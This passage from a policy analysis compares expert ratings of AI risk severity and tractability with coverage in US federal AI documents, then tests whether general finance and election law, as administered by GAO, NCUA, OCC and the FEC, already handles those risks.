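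| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the lab that led the study, told experts to rate severity by whichever kind of harm would reach the highest level. A development that killed nobody but cost $200 billion therefore counted as catastrophic.

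The experts answered under two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no AI-specific measures. In *pragmatic mitigations*, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address AI risks.

### The highest and lowest ratings

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Four of these are in the table, and the fifth is inequality and unemployment, at 11%. The 17% figure for environmental harm and the 7% figure for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site.

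| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
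| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% | 45% |

Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Six risks averaged below 10% under business as usual. No risk averaged below 5% even with mitigations, so these six were between 5% and 10%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence and unsafe use in emergencies, ranked only 20th by severity.

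The experts as a group can therefore tell the top of the list from the bottom. The low end of the interval for dangerous capabilities is 16.9%, well above anything in the bottom six. The ratings are much less useful near the 10% line. The interval for false information starts at 8.9%, so a different panel might have put it among the lowest risks. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level and acknowledge that small changes to the severity scale could move risks across it.

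The intervals show how much the average might change if the researchers had drawn other experts from the same pool, not the range of the true probability. Individual experts differed far more than that. About 80 people rated power centralization, and the width of its interval implies a standard deviation of nearly 30 percentage points around a mean of 18%. Since nobody can answer below zero, many of the answers must have been low and some very high. An average of 5% could mean that everyone said 5%, or that nine in ten said zero and the rest said 50%.

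The estimated chances of catastrophe differ too little to justify ignoring any of these risks on severity alone. If returns to effort are logarithmic, effort does the most good when each risk gets a share proportional to its importance times its tractability. At equal tractability, a risk with a 5% chance of catastrophe should get a little under a quarter of the effort that goes into dangerous capabilities, and one with a 9% chance should get about two-fifths. This supports putting less effort into the lowest-rated risks, but still some, unless starting work on them would use up their small share.

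The actual differences in importance could be much larger, though, because the top severity level has no upper limit. A $100 billion loss and the end of humanity both count as catastrophic. If a catastrophe from weapons would typically be a hundred times worse than one from a low-rated risk, the low-rated risk would deserve only about a quarter of 1% as much effort as weapons. The study can't rule this out, because the experts estimated how likely a catastrophe was, not how bad it would be.

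### Ratings beside coverage

Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a risk-management standard that advises allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the team will next check whether AI developers and large companies respond to risks in proportion to experts' concern. Proportionality is a useful starting test, but if returns to effort are logarithmic, it is the right test only when the risks are equally tractable.

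Federal documents on AI fail that test. They mention dangerous capabilities about 5.7 times for each percentage point of catastrophe risk, compared with 2.2 times for environmental harm and 1.2 for power centralization. The gap is wider for detailed measures, which appear in 40 documents for dangerous capabilities, two for environmental harm and one for power centralization. The closest comparison for inequality and unemployment is Franklin's matrix, where economic and systemic risks averaged 0.30 out of 3.

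Three of the five risks that experts expect to stay above 10% get little coverage. The other two, dangerous capabilities and weapons, each appear in more than a hundred federal documents. These documents mention security vulnerabilities in AI systems more than any other risk, but the experts didn't place them among the five most severe.

Part of that mismatch may exist because work by companies and agencies has already reduced some risks, and the ratings describe only the danger that remains. That can't explain why power centralization and environmental harm have high ratings and thin coverage. An official who said these risks were left out because they're minor would be disagreeing with most of the available expert opinion. She could still say, without contradicting the severity ratings, that a risk is hard to reduce, that another law handles it, or that action isn't due yet.

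### Why AI welfare has no usable rating

The experts also rated AI welfare, but these ratings can't be compared with their ratings of the other risks. None of the ten kinds of harm includes harm to an AI system. Experts were instructed to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems where appropriate. Several commented that their ratings reflected uncertainty about this framing, not a view of how much the risk matters.

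Other parts of the survey had the same problem. The potentially vulnerable groups it listed were all human, from AI developers to members of the public. When the experts assigned responsibility for AI welfare, they disagreed about whether the responsibility was to prevent harm to AI systems or to people.

Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and caution readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that it's unimportant. An analyst should record it as unrated. Listing the low score beside the zero in the federal count would make the neglect of AI welfare look clearly justified, even though the severity scale couldn't measure harm to AI systems. The study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

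### Whether the fall between scenarios measures tractability

Saeri and colleagues list tractability among the things they did not study. The fall from one scenario to the other nevertheless looks like a measure of tractability, because it compares the danger with and without additional effort. The project's own website makes this reading more likely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* ranks risks by how far mitigations lower their severity, and the summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, presents comments from the experts as views on "tractability".

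Their design can't separate tractability from work already under way or from a high starting probability. If mitigations removed 45% of every risk, a 20% chance of catastrophe would fall by 9 points and a 10% chance by only 4.5, although both risks would be equally tractable. The largest falls were among risks that started high, such as dangerous capabilities (about 10 points) and weapons and cyberattacks (9 points).

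Dividing each fall by its starting value removes this effect. Five of the seven relative falls in the table are then between 39% and 47%, too close to rank. Environmental harm, with a relative fall of 29%, stands out as harder to reduce, and competitive dynamics, at 58%, as easier.

The second result is hard to believe as a measure of tractability. Saeri and colleagues describe racing as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the disadvantages alone while everyone shares the benefit. The mitigation scenario assumes that organizations and governments make an effort anyway, which leaves out much of what makes racing hard to stop. The 58% suggests that cooperation would help a great deal, but getting companies to cooperate is a separate problem.

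Relative falls also depend on how much effort the experts imagined. The researchers deliberately kept the scenario description brief because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would mean little even to specialists. They accept that experts may have pictured different policies.

The vagueness matters most for risks that now get little effort. Suppose that the experts pictured $100 million of new spending on each risk, and that people currently spend $100 million on dangerous capabilities and $10 million on power centralization. Spending on dangerous capabilities would double once, for a fall of 44%. Spending on power centralization would grow elevenfold, which is about three and a half doublings, for a fall of 39%. Power centralization would then be only about a quarter as tractable per doubling, even though the two falls are nearly the same.

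Whatever the experts pictured, they gave similar answers for every risk. With mitigations, their ratings fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point severity scale. If tractability varies as much as a hundredfold, as Kwa's argument allows, the question was too vague to reveal it.

### Surveys that asked about remedies

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about tractability directly, but for research areas instead of risks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, led the survey. Of 515 researchers it invited, 53 rated areas from a list of 105, all of them technical. They gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

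- *Importance*: solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- *Tractability*: another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. The table shows the top four, followed by three areas that experts considered important but hard to advance with that budget.

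| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
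| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |
| Stopping models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 11.00 |

Theoretical work on why neural networks learn as they do ended up at the bottom, while research on multi-agent interactions ranked high.

Because the tractability question concerns a fixed sum, the answers already reflect how much money an area gets. Ten million dollars could double the budget of a small field or add 1% to that of a large one. The product is therefore closer to a direct estimate of marginal value than to the product of the framework's first two factors, and multiplying it by neglectedness would count the shortage of effort twice. The estimate is crude because an expert who strongly agrees that $10 million would bring "significant" advances hasn't said how large they would be.

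The ranking is also based on very few answers. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the area would have dropped to third place. The researchers excluded 29 of the 105 areas because fewer than three people rated their importance or tractability.

Those exclusions matter for little-studied risks. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting people who had written key publications in each area, so areas with few publications had fewer obvious candidates. From the ranking alone, an analyst can't tell whether experts rejected an area or hardly anybody felt able to judge it. The survey also left out governance and social research, so power centralization, inequality and environmental harm don't appear as areas.

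*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about 27 measures that AI companies could take. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed it. They judged whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible.

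Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% of experts agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. The figures were 70% to 86% for risk assessments before a model's release and 62% to 87% for independent audits before release. The measures experts most often considered infeasible were identity checks on users (9%), "unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model (8%), and safety cases, in which a company argues to a regulator that its model is safe (7%). Experts also rated these three relatively low on effectiveness.

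The most popular measures aren't specific to one risk, so they may also help with risks that nobody has studied much. A duty to report incidents could turn up harms that no catalogue lists, and it's the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues would adopt on thin evidence. But some measures suit sudden harms better than slow ones. Experts warned that audits might miss slowly evolving risks, and that companies would struggle to run safety drills for gradual damage to democracy. Uuk and colleagues also had no specialists in labour markets, creative industries or education on their list, so their results provide little evidence about unemployment or the devaluation of human effort.

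At least 91% of the experts accepted each of the 27 measures as technically feasible, but they were instructed to make the generous assumptions that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. Several participants objected that effectiveness depended heavily on these "ifs".

A tractability rating is of little use until the analyst knows who is supposed to act and with what resources. In computer security, for example, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) got 4.50 for importance but only 3.25 for tractability in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, more than 90% of experts treated advanced information security, which has the same purpose, as feasible. The results are compatible because a foundation with $10 million can't rebuild the security of several large companies,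 but a law could make the companies pay for it themselves.

### How far to trust the severity ratings

The Delphi panel may have overestimated the danger of all the risks it rated. Its members are specialists in AI risk, and some nominated themselves. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Saeri and colleagues concede all this, but argue that rating 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack.

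Exaggeration distorts the ratios between risk ratings unless it inflates every rating by the same factor. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, so each risk had a different panel, and some panels may have exaggerated more than others. Small panels add to the uncertainty. If the 34 people who rated environmental harm disagreed as much as the 80 who rated power centralization, the 95% interval around their 17% would run from roughly 7% to 27%.

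One question avoided this problem by showing every expert all 24 risks and letting them choose up to three that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If every expert had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so even the top concern was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

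Competitive dynamics and false information are among the five most severe risks but not the five top concerns, while overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and 20th by severity. The experts may have named concerns that were in the news, or they may care about harms that a scale of deaths and dollars doesn't measure well. Weapons, power centralization and dangerous capabilities appear on both lists, so their high ratings are more credible than those of risks on only one list, such as environmental harm.

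The definition of catastrophe is also a problem, because it includes purely financial losses. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities to make weapons, or of it doing harm on a scale "that could kill millions". But an expert could assign points to the top level without expecting anyone to die. PPC Land quotes a participant who noted that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million. By the same arithmetic, two million such workers losing a year's pay would reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The scale describes that level as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output.

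Losses that large are serious, but 11% for unemployment and 12% for weapons may refer to very different events. The scale also puts an authoritarian takeover at the same level as a $100 million loss, so its levels don't match well across kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues admit that the levels may not be equivalent, but argue that any comparison of 24 unlike risks needs a common scale, and say they tested theirs on six experts and adjusted it. The ratings are therefore most useful for comparing risks that would do similar kinds of damage, such as weapons and dangerous capabilities.

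It's also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a forum, Vasco Grilo asked in a comment whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they wouldn't, he suggested, AI might have become associated with dangers that exist anyway. An analyst who wants to know what a rule on AI could prevent needs the difference between the two probabilities, but the study's questions covered only AI.

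Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute this to the tournaments' stricter definitions, such as a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million. Stricter definitions surely explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown that they explain a factor of 60 or more. Saeri and colleagues also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, since their 21.5% for dangerous capabilities would be consistent in this sense with a forecast of about 2%. The platform question they cite also has a threshold of only 1,000 deaths.

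Combining the ratings gives another reason to doubt their absolute level. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated, and MIT Sloan adds that the categories overlap. But anyone who finds 85% absurd has to assume either a great deal of overlap or inflated ratings.

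Slattery's team argues that a 10% risk over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks, including those for US dams. That argument depends on the absolute level of risk being roughly right, though a comparison of power centralization with dangerous capabilities does not. Slattery told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team isn't claiming these things will definitely happen, only that experts think they're worth attention now.

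### Intractable or merely untried

Low tractability ratings are hard to interpret because experts may give them both to risks that people have tried and failed to reduce and to risks that nobody has worked on, which call for opposite conclusions. Suppose, in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty, that a solution exists and will cost at most $10 billion. If people have spent $1 million without success, the next $1 million has about a 7.5% chance of solving the problem, compared with about 0.2% if they have already spent $100 million. The next $1 million is therefore about 35 times more likely to solve the problem that people have hardly tried to solve.

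Doubts about unlearning are mostly of the first kind. Researchers have built unlearning methods, and experts in the survey by Uuk and colleagues pointed to specific weaknesses, such as the risk that a model may recover information the method was meant to remove. The low ratings for access control are different again, because they apply to a budget of $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes.

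The pessimism about power centralization rests on less experience. The expert who called this risk stubbornly persistent said it would be hard to reverse "through technical interventions alone". That is a reason to look beyond technical fixes, and Saeri and colleagues point to competition policy and labour protections. Only one federal AI document sets out detailed measures, so there is little evidence from which to conclude that such policies fail.

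Experts can still be right about a remedy that nobody has tried. They may see that the companies that could block it would lose money, or that no regulator could detect violations. Such reasons deserve weight if the expert can state them, because an analyst can then check whether they apply, which she couldn't do with only a score of 2 out of 5.

Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study in which experts would rate specific mitigations for effectiveness and tractability. That would fix the vague scenario, and it would help most with mitigations that have been tried before. For an untried remedy, even a well-designed survey can only collect forecasts, and an agency might learn more from a small pilot. If the pilot failed for reasons that more money wouldn't fix, the agency could turn to the options that Saeri and colleagues list for risks that are hard to mitigate, such as restricting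 deployment or helping society adapt.

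## Whether general laws already handle the risk

An official can accept the experts' severity ratings and still defend a coverage gap by saying that another law already deals with the risk. Coverage data can't show whether this is true, because AGORA leaves out laws written without AI in mind. Finance is a good sector to check by other means. Experts consider it extremely vulnerable and few federal AI documents mention it, but Congress regulated it heavily long before banks used AI.

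### How the sector comparison works

Hung and colleagues compared coverage with vulnerability in 14 sectors of the economy. The Delphi panel had rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). If v is the rating, the *attention divergence* for one risk in one sector is

(v − 1)/4 − (documents that mention both the risk and the sector)/(documents that mention the risk).

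The first term rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1. The second is the *sector share*, the proportion of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. A positive result means the sector's vulnerability exceeds its share.

For fraud in finance, the median rating is 5, so the first term is about 1. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 20% (about 32) also mention finance and insurance. The divergence is therefore about 0.80.

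The divergence would fall to zero only if all 160 fraud documents mentioned finance, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the needed protection is missing. The fraud category also includes plagiarism and humiliating sexual images, and a bill against fake nude pictures wouldn't need to mention banks. Public administration, one of the most frequently mentioned sectors, appears in 57% of all the documents. If finance appeared in 57% of the fraud documents, its divergence would still be 0.43.

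Hung and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives most pairs of sectors and risks a positive score, because experts gave most sectors medium to high ratings and documents tend to be too narrow to mention many sectors. They therefore ask readers to use the scores only to rank sectors, not to measure the size of any gap.

However, the 32 documents on fraud mention finance about one and a half times as often as federal AI documents in general do. Across the whole corpus, finance appears in 93 of 684 documents, or 13.6%.

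### Why finance ranks first

Hung and colleagues calculate one score per sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives large divergences extra weight. It also removes the sign, so a sector that gets more attention than its ratings suggest can get the same score as one that gets less. That flaw matters little for finance, which clearly gets less. It has a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks but appears in under 30% of the documents on each of the seven broad risk domains. Finance has the largest overall divergence of any sector, even when the researchers leave out AI welfare, which no document mentions.

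A second version of the score adds depth. It replaces the sector share with

√(sector share × (0.1 + 0.9D)),

where D is the proportion of the documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that set out detailed measures. The 0.1 prevents a lack of detailed documents from reducing coverage to zero. Suppose fraud documents treat finance in as much detail as the whole corpus does, which would make D about 0.39. The coverage term is then about 0.30, and the divergence falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Here, including depth makes finance look better covered, even though most of the documents still offer few specifics. Finance and health care have the two highest scores on this version.

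Both sectors are heavily regulated, which may be partly why they rank so high. Governments tend to regulate a sector closely when its failures do a lot of damage, which is also a reason for experts to call it vulnerable. If the existing rules work, legislators have less need for new ones about AI. An index that subtracts AI-specific coverage from vulnerability will then tend to flag the sectors where the archive omits the most law. Hung and colleagues still think the divergence deserves attention, because AI may bring problems, such as opaque decisions, that general rules don't fully address.

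### What financial law already covers

The most useful evidence on this is *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff reviewed the relevant rules and interviewed officials at seven federal financial regulators, along with banks, technology providers and consumer groups.

Officials told GAO that financial laws generally apply whether or not a firm uses AI. A lender who discriminates by race breaks the same law whether it assesses applicants by hand or with a machine-learning model. GAO gives several examples of laws that address AI risks even though they were not written to do so.

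| Risk from a financial firm's AI | Law not specific to AI | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biased lending | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics |
| False or misleading information | Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 | No unfair, deceptive or abusive practices |
| Leaks of customer data | Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Limits on disclosure, and safeguards for customer information |
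| Losses from flawed models | Federal Deposit Insurance Act | Safe and sound operation |
| Disrupted trading | Market Access Rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Brokers must control the risks of the market access they have or provide |

Regulators have also used these powers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took six AI-related enforcement actions between 2020 and GAO's audit, including one against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. The SEC brought at least eight in 2023 and 2024, some against firms that had made false claims about using AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued 17 AI-related supervisory findings of a type it calls "matters requiring attention".

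Those totals show that the laws apply to AI, but not how often firms break them. Six actions in about five years could mean that most firms comply or that the Bureau rarely checks. Reviews of a group of firms are more informative because they also record the firms with no violations. The OCC examined AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023 and issued no matters requiring attention, although some banks had classified their AI models as low risk and all seven provided little information about how they tested for bias. The SEC examined about 30 investment advisers in 2023 and found that most lacked comprehensive policies on AI and several had misrepresented how they used it.

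Officials at most of the regulators believed their existing legal authority was generally sufficient for now. They were judging their own powers, so their opinion alone would be weak support. GAO also found that the banking regulators' guidance on managing models generally matched practices recommended by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

None of this settles the fraud case, because GAO's audit didn't cover criminals' use of AI. General law covers part of that problem. Besides the fraud statutes, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's losses when a thief moves money without her permission, but it generally doesn't protect her if a cloned voice persuades her to send the money herself. If AI leads thieves to break into fewer accounts and deceive more account holders, more losses will fall outside the Act's protection. An analyst would need data on those losses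 to say how much of the 0.80 reflects a real problem.

### The credit union regulator's missing tools

For AI that financial firms use themselves, GAO found a much narrower shortfall than the sector ranking suggests. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, lacked two tools that the banking regulators had.

One was adequate guidance on managing models. The banking regulators' guidance applied to every kind of model. NCUA's, last updated in October 2016, dealt only with models of interest rate risk, although credit unions also used models to approve loans and detect fraud. NCUA examiners could consult the banking regulators' guidance but didn't have to follow it.

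The other was authority over vendors. Credit unions typically can't afford to build AI systems, so they buy them. Banking regulators can examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself, but NCUA has no such power over credit unions' vendors. In 2015, GAO asked Congress to consider granting that power, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. NCUA's chairman replied that the power might reduce the quality and quantity of services available to credit unions.

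NCUA had written to one credit union about an AI-driven programme that approved loans instantly, without steps such as verifying the borrower's income. If a vendor sold the same faulty model to fifty credit unions, NCUA couldn't examine the vendor and would have to deal with the problem at each credit union.

Still, the sector comparison puts all of finance at the top of its ranking, on a score that combines 24 risks. GAO's main findings concern one set of guidance that needs rewriting and one power that Congress could grant. Neither change would lower the divergence score much. For example, if NCUA published excellent guidance on models of every kind without mentioning AI, AGORA would leave it out.

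NCUA has only partly acted on GAO's recommendation. CU Times (2025) reported in July that NCUA thought guidance on specific uses of AI would work better than the broader update GAO wanted. By March 2026 NCUA had launched a web page of AI resources, but GAO judged that this wasn't the detailed guidance it had asked for and kept the recommendation open.

### Rules that changed after the audit

The banking regulators' guidance has since weakened. In April 2026 they withdrew the text that GAO had used as its benchmark. Its replacement, announced in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The regulators said they excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. They also said they won't criticize a bank for not following the guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks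 with more than $30 billion in assets.

Banks still have a legal duty to operate safely, so a regulator can act if a chatbot or payment agent causes serious trouble. But examiners no longer have a shared description of good practice for the newest systems. The NCUA's disadvantage relative to the banking regulators also shrank, but credit unions were no better protected.

The OCC filled part of this gap in November with a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing generative and agentic systems, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent executive order (OCC, 2026). The OCC advises examiners to consider what would happen if a system failed, as well as how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks themselves,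 according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Regulators are also revising their advice on vendors. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a joint proposal from agencies including NCUA, and Newsroom America reports that comments are open until December 16. The guidance could help credit unions choose and monitor their suppliers, but only Congress can give NCUA the power to examine those suppliers.

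State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for AI examinations in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The federal count omits this playbook because it comes from the states, and it omits the OCC's framework because Hung and colleagues' data end in January 2026. Even a careful check of existing law can therefore be out of date within a year. Finance has both gained and lost protection since GAO's audit.

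### Election deepfakes and the missing quorum

Coverage data can make a gap look larger than it is, as in finance. Pointing to existing law can also hide a gap, as in a decision on election deepfakes by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law.

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC over deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people). The FEC's notice *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) summarizes the petition as a request to clarify that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deliberately deceptive campaign ads made with AI. In September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking. It instead adopted an interpretive rule explaining how its existing regulations apply, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition,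 Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024).

The Commission reasoned that the statute is "technology neutral" and so covers the specified fraud when committed by any means, including AI. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, by Torchinsky and Roberts, quotes this explanation and reports that the commissioners approved it 5 to 1.

The statute prohibits only two kinds of fraud, which limits how much it protects voters. A candidate or a candidate's agent may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to solicit money. The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, called these prohibitions narrow and argued that the Commission lacked the legal authority to ban deceptive AI content in campaign ads more generally.

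| Deepfake | Do the two prohibitions cover it? |
|---|---|
| A campaign clones a rival's voice and sends the rival's supporters to the wrong polling place | Probably, because the campaign pretends to speak for the rival and damages him |
| A scammer clones a candidate's voice to ask for donations | Yes |
| A group with no ties to any candidate posts a fake video of one taking a bribe and asks for no money | No |

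For a gap analysis, the Commission's reasoning implies that a new rule might be redundant because existing law already covers a deepfake. Cooksey's implies that the deepfake remains unregulated under campaign finance law until Congress acts, because the Commission has no power to ban it. Existing law applies in the first two rows of the table but not in the third.

Public Citizen objected that without a clear rule, campaigns wouldn't be deterred from using deepfakes, which were spreading quickly (Common Dreams, *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes*). The interpretive rule partly answers this, because a campaign can no longer argue that the ban doesn't apply to AI, but it doesn't cover deepfakes that fall outside both prohibitions. Voters also may not be warned that an ad uses AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence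 (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024), rules that require ads to name their sponsor appear to apply to AI-generated ads, but they don't require the sponsor to disclose the use of AI.

For most of the period since then, the FEC couldn't have enforced either prohibition. It needs at least four commissioners to approve enforcement, and it lost its quorum in the spring of 2025. Greenwood (2026) reported on December 2, in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, that only two remain. More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third of them are close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026) described the same problem in October, just before the midterm elections.

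The Senate may soon confirm two Republican nominees, which would bring the Commission to four members and restore its quorum. But enforcement takes four votes, so the two Republicans and two Democrats would have to agree every time. The Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without the Commission, but it would have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and it probably couldn't do so before the election's votes were counted.

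This history might look like progress in coverage data. The interpretive rule applies a general law to AI, so AGORA could include it as a document on election deepfakes. AGORA would then still count it during the roughly 19 months when the FEC could not act on it.

### A five-step test of existing law

In finance and elections, general laws fall short at different steps between being written and protecting people. An analyst who is told that general law handles a risk can check those steps in order.

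1. *Does the law apply?* It has to cover this harm when this kind of person or company causes it.
2. *Does a public body have authority* over whoever causes the harm?
3. *Does that body have the capacity to act*, including staff, expertise and the ability to take formal decisions?
4. *Does it enforce the law?*
5. *Can victims get redress*, such as compensation or a corrected decision?

| Step | Biased lending model at a large bank | Faulty vendor model at a credit union | Deepfake of a rival candidate |
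|---|---|---|---|
| Law applies | Yes | Yes, to the credit union | Only to the two prohibited kinds |
| Authority | Yes | Over the credit union but not the vendor | Yes, for those two kinds |
| Capacity | Yes, though the main guidance on models excludes generative AI | Limited, because the guidance covers only interest rate models | No, because the FEC has no quorum |
| Enforcement | Some AI-related actions, but few details on bias | One formal finding and one letter on AI by May 2025 | Impossible for the FEC since spring 2025 |
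| Redress | The applicant can sue, if she can find out why the bank rejected her | Unclear | Slow and indirect |

The first "no" answer helps identify the remedy. Congress would have to change the statute to cover the independent group's bribery video, and new commissioners would not help. The law is adequate for the cloned voice of a rival, and the Senate could restore the commission's capacity by confirming two commissioners. NCUA can rewrite its guidance, but it needs Congress to give it authority over vendors. Recording all four as "insufficient coverage" would hide these differences and might lead a legislator to draft a law when the problem is a shortage of officials.

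Enforcement is the hardest step to judge from public records. NCUA's single formal finding on AI, like the Bureau's six actions, could reflect either good compliance or few checks. The analyst can resolve some of the doubt by looking for examinations of firms chosen without regard to complaints, or by asking how many staff can inspect a model.

Official reviews mostly examine agencies and give redress the least attention. In 2023 the law firm AWO started instead from the people harmed. In an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, it worked through hypothetical uses of AI and asked whether UK law would protect people effectively. It concluded that broad laws on data protection and equality applied but often failed to prevent harm or give people a workable route to redress, which a list of applicable laws would not have shown.

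US lending law has a similar weakness. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a rejected applicant sue, and lenders must give her specific reasons for the rejection. But GAO warns that some AI models are so hard to explain that lenders may be unable to provide those reasons, which would leave her no way of knowing whether she has a case. In elections, a person whose voice a campaign has cloned must complain to the FEC. If the FEC does nothing for 120 days, he can ask a court to order it to act. He can sue the campaign under the Federal Election Campaign Act only if the FEC ignores that order, and by then the election may be long over.

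Enforcement and redress can partly substitute for each other. When each victim loses a lot and can prove it, lawsuits may deter companies even if the regulator is weak. If a model overcharges a million borrowers by $20 each, few will hire a lawyer, and protection depends mostly on the regulator or a class action. Some "no" answers are therefore more serious than others. A missing law or authority usually removes public protection altogether, while weak redress does less damage if regulators prevent most of the harm.

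She also has to run the test separately for each risk, even within one sector. GAO describes "herding", in which many firms' AI models make similar decisions, perhaps because the firms bought them from the same supplier or trained them on the same data. In a falling market, such models could all sell together and turn a decline into a crash, although some market participants expect the models to be varied enough to prevent this. The Market Access Rule requires each broker to control the risks of its own orders, so a hundred brokers could all comply and still cause the crash together. The law that handles one firm's faulty trading model may therefore do little about this kind of multi-agent risk, though exchanges' automatic trading halts would limit the damage.

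## Whether the omission was a decision with sound reasons

An official who can't point to an existing law may defend a coverage gap by saying that her agency considered the risk and had good reasons not to address it. To check this, an analyst must find out whether anyone made such a decision and whether the reasons were sound. A collection of laws and rules seldom contains either answer, but other records sometimes do.

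### Five kinds of inaction

McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, define policy inaction as not intervening on an issue within a body's actual or potential remit when a plausible intervention was available. They distinguish five types by what drives the inaction. The last column of the table adds the traces an analyst might look for.

| Type | Why nothing happens | Likely traces |
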